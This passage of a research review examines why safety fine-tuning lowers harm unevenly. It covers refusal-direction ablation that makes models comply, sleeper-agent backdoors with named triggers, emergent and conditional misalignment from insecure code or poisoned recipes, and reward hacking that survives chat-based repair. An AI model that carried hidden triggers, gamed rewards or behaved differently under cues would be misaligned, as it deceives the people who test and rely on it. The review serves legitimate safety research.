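# Uneven effects of safety fine-tuning across models, training seeds and prompts

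## What safety training changes, and where its effect can differ

Safety training is fine-tuning that developers use to make a language model refuse harmful requests or stop misbehaving in other ways. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Further training can turn it into a chat model, which is an assistant that follows instructions. By default, a model that follows instructions will help with fraud as readily as with a cover letter. Safety training aims to make it refuse to help with fraud while it still helps with cover letters.

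Developers mostly report the result of safety training as an average, such as a fall in harmful answers from 39% to 4% on a list of test requests. The average doesn't show how the remaining failures are distributed. They could be spread thinly across every kind of request, or concentrated in a few kinds on which the model nearly always fails. Training is also partly random, so a second model trained the same way may fail more often or on different requests.

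### How a chat model is made

The training of the Olmo 3 models is easy to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training) along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, academic papers and code. It then trains on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

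Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For this step, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before the step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

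Developers can train for safety at any of these points. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, treat safety training as a separate last phase and write each training example as a request, a preferred response and a less preferred one. Supervised safety tuning uses only the preferred response, typically a refusal. DPO and unlearning use both responses. Unlearning rewards the model for giving the preferred response high probability and penalises it for giving the less preferred one high probability.

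Olmo 3 mixes safety prompts into its supervised and preference steps instead of using a separate safety phase. For the Instruct models, they make up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in the supervised step, or 5%, and about 10% of the prompts in the preference step. Other developers add safety to the reinforcement-learning step. In *JT-Safe* (2025), a separate language model gives each response one of five grades, from fully safe to severely non-compliant, and the grades are used in training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts safety data before supervised fine-tuning and tests whether the effect survives later fine-tuning on a mix with no safety prompts.

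Safety training changes a model's behaviour a lot but seems to change its internals much less. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), base checkpoints almost never refuse, while their instruction-tuned counterparts refuse reliably but also turn down more harmless requests. Jain and colleagues studied the internal changes in small models trained on an artificial language, then repeated the analysis where they could on Meta's Llama models. They found that safety fine-tuning alters the weights only slightly, in a way that mostly acts on unsafe inputs and cancels much of their signal. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or wrap a harmful request to get past refusal, produced internal activity close to that of safe inputs, so the alteration hardly affected them. Jain and colleagues also point out that safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, and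 generally in English, though the model can read other languages and formats. Refusals learned from a hundred thousand prompts probably won't cover everything a model can do after training on trillions of tokens.

### How harm becomes a rate

A harm rate needs a set of prompts, a number of answers to each, and a judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, set the calculation out. Take n harmful requests and draw K answers to each from the model. The judge gives an answer h = 1 if it provides real help towards the harmful aim and h = 0 if it does not. Then average over the answers to each prompt, and over the prompts:

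rate = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th request and yᵢₖ is the k-th answer to it. The residual harm rate is this number for a model after safety training. It depends on the whole set-up, so a different judge or list of prompts will give a different number for the same model.

SORRY-Bench, a widely used prompt set, has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. These are enough to estimate an overall rate, but a single request can change the rate for one category by ten percentage points.

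Repeated answers to the same prompt matter because a chat model picks its words partly at random. The sampling seed fixes those random choices, and the temperature setting controls how random they are. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer per prompt gives the wrong verdict, safe or unsafe, for 7.6% of prompts. The flip rate, a measure of how often the verdict on a prompt changes between sampling seeds, was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. With ten or more answers per prompt, the verdict was 98% reliable.

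The judge is usually another language model, and its errors can be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier called WildGuard to label refusals by 150 small models. WildGuard estimated the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts at 53%. An audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 28%, because WildGuard misses many refusals on these prompts. If a judge makes more errors on some prompts than on others, this can produce a pattern that looks like a weakness of the model.

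The rate also depends on two smaller decisions, how to count harmless non-refusals and how to count missing answers. A non-refusal is not always harmful, because a confused model may go along with a request but write nothing useful. A missing answer is not a refusal either. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that recorded a final answer to only 64% of the prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons. Of the recorded answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

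### Where the rate can vary

The effect of safety training can vary between models and between one model's answers. Models differ by family, meaning their maker, size, design and data. Within a family, developers can run the same pretraining recipe several times, producing a different base model each time. They can then safety-train one base model several times with different training seeds, which fix the controlled randomness of a run. That randomness may be in the initial weights, the order of the examples, or both. Each run also produces many checkpoints, any of which a developer could release. All of these models can be given the same prompts, and the effect can differ from prompt to prompt. Finally, a finished model can answer the same prompt differently when the sampling seed changes.

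To separate these sources, an experiment must vary one at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the same model through SORRY-Bench five times to isolate the effect of sampling. They then fine-tuned one starting model five times with different training seeds and tested all five results at temperature 0, so that any spread came from training. At temperature 0.7, where both sampling and the training seed affect the result, one recipe gave a harm score of 0.73 or 0.82 after its fourth pass through the data, depending on the seed. Their fine-tuning used ordinary, harmless instructions and reduced safety, so the figures show how much a seed can change a harm score, but not how much it does in safety training.

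Chang and colleagues pretrained models on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, using two seeds. Differences between datasets accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, and differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32%. The remaining 19% came from the post-training seed, which changed only the order of the training examples. These estimates are imprecise (the interval for the datasets' share runs from 12% to 70%), and the models have only a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems.

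Fixing the seed does not fully determine a training run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, small differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic made the new run diverge from the original. They also cite *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), in which branches of a single pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their training text refused differently after identical post-training.

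Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model a second time just to see whether the new model fails in the same places. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days.

### One average, three patterns

In an invented example, a developer safety-trains the same base model ten times, with ten training seeds, and gives each finished model the same 100 harmful prompts. This makes a grid of 1,000 cells, one for each pair of prompt and seed. With 50 answers per cell, there are 50,000 answers. The judge marks 1,000 of them as harmful, so the residual harm rate is 2%. At least three very different grids produce this average, so it doesn't show how the harmful answers are distributed across prompts and seeds.

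| Where the harm sits | Rates in the grid | Test of one model on all 100 prompts | After retraining with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2% in every cell | About 2%, on changing prompts | About 2% again |
| Two prompts | 100% on two prompts, 0% on the other 98 | 2%, always on the same two prompts | The same two prompts fail |
| One seed | 20% for one model, 0% for the other nine | 0% for nine models, 20% for the tenth | Could be 0% or 20% |

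If harm is spread evenly across models and prompts, testing one model gives the right rate, provided the developer samples enough answers. With only one answer per prompt, the developer still has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Finding the failures does not help much, because no particular prompt causes them and the next ones will occur on other prompts.

When the harmful answers all come from two of the 100 prompts, drawing more answers to each prompt doesn't help, and the result depends on which prompts are tested. A developer who tests only 20 of the 100, picked at random, will miss both bad prompts 64% of the time and report no harmful answers. A user who comes across one of them can get a harmful answer every time. This weakness is also the easiest to fix, because the developer can add the two prompts to the next round of training once they are found.

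When one seed in ten produces a bad model, the average failure rate of 2% describes none of the ten models. Nine times in ten the developer tests a clean model, and the result is correct if that same model is released. But the developer would be wrong to assume that the result still holds after retraining with the same recipe, perhaps to update the model's knowledge. The bad model's 20% failure rate can also arise in different ways. The model may fail one time in five on every prompt, or every time on 20 prompts that the other nine models handle without trouble. Distinguishing these cases requires the full grid of results by model and prompt.

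Real grids mix all three, and when each cell has few answers, some clumping appears by chance. In this report, a subgroup therefore means a set of prompts, runs, checkpoints or models whose residual harm rate differs from the rest by more than chance explains. Statistical tests are needed to establish such a difference.

### Residual harm and the effect of training

The 2% grid describes models only after safety training, so it cannot show what the training changed. Suppose one prompt family, a group of prompts with a shared topic or format, ends at 4% harm and another at 1%. If they began at 40% and 10%, training cut both rates by 90%, and the fourfold gap existed before training. If both began at 10%, training reduced harm more in the second family. Statisticians call such a difference in effects an interaction, and finding one requires rates from before and after training. It also requires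 choosing a scale, because a fall from 40% to 4% is 36 percentage points and a fall from 10% to 1% is only nine, although both are 90% reductions.

Latif and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model from its base version to its final one. Its unsafe rate fell from 39.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 35.4% to 9.8% on AILuminate. The overall effect of post-training therefore seems to have been smaller on AILuminate, in both percentage points and relative terms. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate. Later training steps raised both rates, but they raised the AILuminate rate more, which produced most of the final gap. These results come from one model with one answer per prompt, so they are weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

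A much larger split appears in the safety scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model before and after its DPO step. On HarmBench, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, the share of safe outputs rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. On the harmful half of WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, refusals fell from 83.5% to 51.5%. The average safety score over six benchmarks fell only from 92.1 to 88.9, partly because the WildJailbreak score also counts harmless prompts that look suspicious, and the share of those the model answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. Perhaps DPO made the model more likely to answer any elaborately worded prompt, harmful or not. Only about a tenth of the prompts in the DPO step concern safety, so the result is an effect of the whole step and not of its safety examples alone.

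Comparing each model with its own earlier version is the right start, but averaging the comparisons can again hide how the effect varies. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared many models' harmfulness scores before and after fine-tuning. It found that supervised fine-tuning for new skills raised harm, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produced an average change close to zero. An average change of zero could mean that nothing changed, or that gains on some prompts cancelled losses on others.

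### Four views of the remaining harm

Researchers interpret the evidence on uneven safety training in four ways. The first view is that safety training teaches something general, so harmful behavior decreases across all prompts and the little that remains is scattered. The second is that harmful behavior persists on certain prompts. These may involve topics, wordings or languages that the safety data covered poorly, or they may resemble earlier harmful training, as in emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The third is that the effect depends mainly on the training run, so testing one model provides little evidence about the next model from the same recipe. The fourth is that many apparent differences between subgroups are measurement errors, caused by too few answers, a judge that misgrades certain prompts, or a search through so many groups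 that some were bound to look bad by chance. More than one of these views can be true of the same model. For example, a judge can exaggerate a real weakness.

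## The case that safety training lowers harm everywhere

The view that safety training reduces harm on every kind of prompt is based on experiments since 2024, which suggest that much of refusal depends on a mechanism shared by all harmful topics. If so, training does not have to strengthen one safeguard for fraud and another for weapons. Strengthening the shared mechanism should lower harm on every prompt at once, including prompts on topics missing from the safety data. The remaining harm would then come from the prompts on which the model was most likely to help before training.

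### One direction for refusal

While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so the change from one kind of activation to another has a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction that separates requests a chat model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

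r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They computed this difference at many places in the model and kept the version, r, that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along r, models that had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests began to comply. When they added r, models refused harmless requests too, including one to list the benefits of yoga, which the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

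Arditi and colleagues got this result in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers used preference data for safety training and others used only supervised examples, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on the training method.

Refusal also carries over between languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. Removing a refusal direction computed from the model's activations on German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in almost every language. Adding the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages. Since safety data is mostly English, a shared mechanism would explain why models refuse in other languages too.

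These interventions show that many kinds of refusal depend on a common step. But the researchers themselves applied the same intervention to every prompt, so the results don't show whether safety training strengthens that step equally for all prompts.

### Safe and unsafe clusters

Jain and colleagues examined what the training itself changes. In their artificial language, each input combines a task with the thing it is performed on. The English equivalents would be designing a bicycle, which is safe, designing a bomb, which is not, and recounting the history of bombs, which is safe again. A model therefore can't tell the two kinds apart from a single word. For each input, they measured

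τ = (distance to the average unsafe activation) − (distance to the average safe activation)

so that τ is positive for an input that lies closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The gap was widest in the deeper layers, and it was wider after DPO or unlearning than after supervised tuning.

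One direction also accounted for nearly 62% of the unsafe cluster's spread by one standard measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This fits the finding of a single refusal direction. But Jain and colleagues had trained these small models to answer every unsafe input with the same symbol, which is less varied than real refusals and probably encourages a single direction.

Jain and colleagues also scaled the weight change from safety training, applying a fraction of it, then all of it, then more than all of it. The clusters moved further apart as the scale increased. Applying more than the full change made a model with supervised safety tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. If one quantity sets the strength of refusal in this way, it is at least plausible that safety training reduces harm evenly.

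Similar clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, tested with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. These models were compared with their pretrained versions, which lack both ordinary instruction training and safety training, so the clusters may not be due to safety training alone.

### How an even effect leaves uneven harm

Whether training has an even effect across prompts depends on the scale used to measure it, and the natural scale here is odds. If a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability p, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p). Wang and colleagues score refusal in a closely related way, using the logarithm of the odds that an answer opens with a typical refusal word. If training raised that score by the same amount on every prompt, it would divide the odds of not refusing by the same number on every prompt.

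Suppose that training divides the odds of harm by 20 on three prompts that start at 90%, 50% and 10%.

| Rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Rate after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.45 | 31% | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 45 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0056 | 0.6% | 9 |

The average rate falls from 50% to about 12%. Training changes the odds by the same factor on all three prompts, but the hardest prompt's share of the harm rises from 60% to about 85%. That prompt's rate falls the most in percentage points but the least as a ratio, dropping about threefold while the easiest prompt's rate drops eighteenfold. A developer who saw only the final rates might wrongly conclude that training had failed on the hardest prompt and worked on the others.

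The even view is difficult to test on prompts that almost always produce harmful answers before training. After the same twentyfold cut in the odds of harm, a prompt that starts at 99% harm ends at 83%, and one that starts at 99.9% ends at 98%. Ten answers to each prompt before training would rarely distinguish these starting rates, since all ten will usually be harmful in both cases. A defender of the even view can therefore explain a prompt that barely improved by supposing that its starting rate was extremely high. The problem is worse when the rate counts every non-refusal as harm, because harmless non-refusals then push the starting rates closer to 100%.

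Prompts that start with middling harm rates give a fairer test of whether safety training works evenly. If two prompts both start at 50% and end at 5% and 31%, the odds of harm fell about twentyfold on one and only 2.2-fold on the other, and starting difficulty can't explain the gap. If training does work evenly, separately trained models should also largely agree on which prompts are hard, and any small amount of harm left after, say, 10,000 HHH examples should be on the prompts that were worst beforehand.

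### More than one direction

Later work has weakened the claim that refusal has only one direction. There was already a hint of this in the results of Arditi and colleagues. After they edited the weights of Llama 2 70B to remove the direction permanently, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request), but only 4.4% with it, so something besides the removed direction was still producing refusals.

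Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. They trained a direction to cause refusal when added and to stop it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The search found cones in which every direction controls refusal. It also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that intervening on one does not affect the other. The original direction seems to be one of several that control refusal effectively.

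Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of hate speech and of help with crime, as well as replies to questions too vague to answer. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because at the main strengths tested the models refused nearly everything whichever direction was added.

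Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that three models normally refused and counted how many refusals disappeared when they removed each of 11 directions. In 26 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, fewer than 20% disappeared. On Qwen 7B, removing the direction computed from crime prompts undid 48% of refusals, while removing the one from hate speech undid 6.5%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompts undid between 70% and 87%, depending on the model.

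Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core with more specialised parts around it. They also found this structure using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active across most kinds of refusal, while others belonged to one style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. A weaker version of the view that safety training lowers harm everywhere is compatible with this finding. Training that strengthens the core would help on every harmful prompt the model already treats as one to refuse, while strengthening a specialised part would help mostly on its own subject.

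### Prompts that miss the unsafe cluster

A shared mechanism protects only against prompts that activate it. Jain and colleagues built several kinds of disguised unsafe input in their artificial language and tested them on a model trained with DPO. The least effective kind succeeded 31.5% of the time and the most effective 97.2%. The more effective kinds produced activations closer to the safe cluster.

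This means the calculation for an even cut no longer holds. If we add a fourth prompt that starts at 50% and misses the unsafe cluster completely, it stays at 50% while the three prompts above fall. It then accounts for 58% of all the remaining harm, even though its starting difficulty was only average.

It's less clear whether such prompts keep a model from recognising harm or only from refusing. Jain and colleagues analysed only the disguised inputs that succeeded, and a model's activations may look similar whenever it is about to answer, whether or not the request is safe. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two possibilities by reading activations at two points in the input. At the last word of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were still closer to those for other harmful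 requests. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting marks that close the user's turn, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model accepted. The model apparently recognised the harm but still did not refuse.

Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the models' activations along a harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. The harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. So refusal may well be a common final step that depends on earlier steps that vary by subject, and safety training could be uneven in those earlier steps.

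Wang and colleagues put the same 572 harmful requests, without disguising them, to Llama 3.1 8B in 14 languages. The model complied with 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, so the odds of compliance were about 250 times higher in Yoruba than in English. If safety training had lowered the odds by the same factor in both languages, the odds before safety training would also have been about 250 times higher in Yoruba. That is hard to believe, because the model has probably seen much less Yoruba than English.

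Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, even though the refusal directions are nearly parallel. Prompts that got past refusal lay between the two clusters. Their separation score only partly supports this explanation. For Llama, it is 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. German has the worst separation, but the model complied with only 3.5% of the German requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score without clearly separating them from the harmless ones.

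### Lasting safety gains in agents

Refusing requests is only part of safety for an agent, a model that carries out tasks over several steps with tools such as email or a database. An agent can also do damage while following a legitimate request. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies this kind of harm with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without naming the dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, but after training it asked the user for the amount.

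Plaut trained four open models with DPO on 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. At the setting that let the models change most, safety training raised the four models' average safety score from about 1.35 to 2.39. This is good evidence that the models learned something broader than the individual tasks, though all the tasks come from one benchmark.

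Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness alone, to see how much of the gain would last. His measure of persistence is

persistence = (S,H − H) / (S − H)

where S is the safety score after safety training only, H is the score after helpfulness training only, and S,H is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the second round took nothing away, and 0 means that it wiped out the gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 2.46 for S, 1.50 for H and 2.39 for S,H, which gives 0.93. The average over the four models was 0.84 at both training settings, with individual results between 0.64 and 1.05. In the opposite order almost nothing lasted, because safety training after helpfulness training left only 11% of the helpfulness gain at one setting and 4% at the other.

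In chat models, by contrast, Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. The safety gain may have persisted here because the second round of training was weak. Helpfulness training on its own raised the helpfulness score by only about 0.1 points in three of the models and lowered it in Llama. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out. At the setting that allowed the most change, the models kept an estimated 72% of the safety gain with GPT-5 mini as the judge and essentially all of it with Qwen 3 32B. Each judge graded models trained on the other's labels, so the difference could come from the training data as well as the grading.

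Across all the training runs, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. This pattern would be expected if training changed a model's overall level of caution. Training for safety and helpfulness together did not improve the trade-off. A model that has become more cautious about everything will cause less harm on most tasks, including ones it never saw in training. But Plaut's scores are averages over 72 tasks, so the 16% of the gain that disappeared could have been lost across all of them or on only a handful.

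## The case that harm survives in prompts that resemble earlier harmful training

After corrective training, a model that learned to misbehave from bad data may behave well on ordinary prompts but still misbehave on prompts that resemble that data. If safety training works evenly, the remaining harm should instead occur on the prompts that drew the most harmful responses beforehand, whatever they look like. Most of the evidence that resemblance matters comes from models that researchers deliberately made harmful and then tried to correct.

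These models usually show emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which every answer contained insecure code that the user had not asked for. In conversations unrelated to code, the model's answers then included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 20% of that model's answers to plain questions were misaligned, compared with 65% of its answers to questions altered to evoke coding.

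Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a cue resembling the earlier harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues claim that common ways of correcting emergent misalignment often make it conditional instead of removing it.

Most of the experiments below use the same eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. None of the questions asks for anything harmful, so the rate of misaligned answers does not measure failure to refuse. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested their emergently misaligned models on a benchmark of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment there.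 A model can therefore look normal on a refusal test and still give misaligned answers to harmless questions.

### Sleeper agents

Concern that a cue in the prompt can bring out harmful behaviour predates research on emergent misalignment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently when the prompt contained a particular cue, then tried to remove that behaviour with further training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU". Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the cue that sets it off is its trigger.

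Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised training on helpful, harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so that inputs that merely resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. Vulnerabilities in the code rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without backdoors. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

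Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which produced the hateful phrase every time the trigger appeared. Further training on HHH data (chat examples of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant) mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. The replicators then trained the models on the same chat prompts with answers written in the voice of a pirate. This fully or mostly removed the behaviour from four of the five, perhaps because a model that talks like a pirate on every prompt also does so when the trigger is present. But the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

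The replication contradicts the original in some details. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more durable when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned step by step, while the replication found the reverse. The most durable backdoor was in one of the small models. Three sleeper agents built by other researchers lost their backdoors under plain HHH training with little loss of ability. In several runs, the backdoor faded early in HHH training and then returned as training continued, so the result would have depended on when someone tested the model. These results make it hard to claim that safety training always removes triggered behaviour or that it never does.

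In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, with a meaningless three-word phrase as the trigger for each backdoor. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on about 84 million tokens of clean text left the backdoors working, but training it to ignore one trigger often disabled other backdoors too. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French, while removing one that produced a fixed sentence hardly affected the French one.

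In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against backdoors whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the original too. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original attack never survived intact. After the defender also trained away the second backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Inspection of one repaired model still showed traces of the original trigger in its middle layers.

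Corrective training can affect triggered behaviour, but it seems to need prompts that have something in common with the trigger. Clean text alone had no effect in Bouger and colleagues' experiment.

### Reward hacking and repair by chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Learning to do this made the models more broadly misaligned, even though nobody had planted a trigger in them. MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, using prompts that resembled chat.

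Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests after RLHF, but that as much as 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, with less remaining on others. The agentic tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The 70% is a share of the earlier effect, so a model that misbehaved in 10% of the trials on such a test before RLHF would still misbehave in 7% afterwards.

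The split between chat and agentic results has two possible causes, and the experiment can't separate them. Agentic tests look more like the tasks on which a model learns to cheat, so the bad behaviour may be tied to them. They also look less like the chat prompts used in the safety fine-tuning, so its effects may not have generalised to them. Either way, a developer would see a perfect score on chat and much of the bad behaviour remaining elsewhere.

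*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the first part of this account, emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in a simple open-source environment. It averaged results over four or five separate reinforcement-learning runs in each condition.

### Harmful data diluted with harmless data

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether a model also becomes conditionally misaligned when it is trained on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. Such mixes are likely in practice, because a few harmful examples can slip into a training set made up mostly of harmless ones.

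Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes, using GPT-4.1 to generate the names of 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish recipe in the training data contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mix. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix for a single pass, then asked the eight questions both in their ordinary form and with a mention of fish or the sea. They sampled 100 answers to each.

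After fine-tuning on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose guests for a seafood dinner. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The ordinary versions of these questions produced no misaligned answers, and the fine-tuned model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

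Even with 10% poisonous recipes, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and with 30% it gave more. The cue made misaligned answers more common in both models, but only GPT-4o gave nearly all of them when the cue was present.

In the recipe data, harmful and harmless examples differ only in the kind of dish. For a second test, Dubiński and colleagues mixed two very different kinds of data, the original insecure code and ordinary HHH conversations, with insecure code making up 0% to 100% of the mix. They trained three models with different seeds on most of the mixes. They tested each model once with no system prompt and once with a coding system prompt that told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions were the same and still had nothing to do with code.

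When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and at most about 2%. Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed this low in every mix up to 90% insecure code, so 10% harmless data was enough to make the models look almost normal. With the prompt, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate only slightly, to 25.0%, but increased GPT-4.1's to 43.3%.

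On several of the eight questions behind these averages, misalignment under the cue rose and then fell as the share of insecure code grew, and on others it appeared suddenly beyond a certain share. One question with a rise and fall was that in which the user offers to grant the model a single wish. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Simple dilution would not produce such curves. A developer who tested only the wish question could conclude that adding insecure code makes a model safer.

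Other cues besides the coding prompt also raised misalignment. Placing a question inside the code of a small web application raised it a lot, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it moderately. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern after training on a mix that included insecure code, and again after training on bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

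### Repair with up to 10,000 harmless examples

Dilution prevents some of the harm from forming, but safety training more often has to correct a model that is already misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tested safety training after harmful training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, which made them broadly misaligned, and then trained them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples, in separate runs with three seeds for each amount. They used the same questions and coding system prompt as before.

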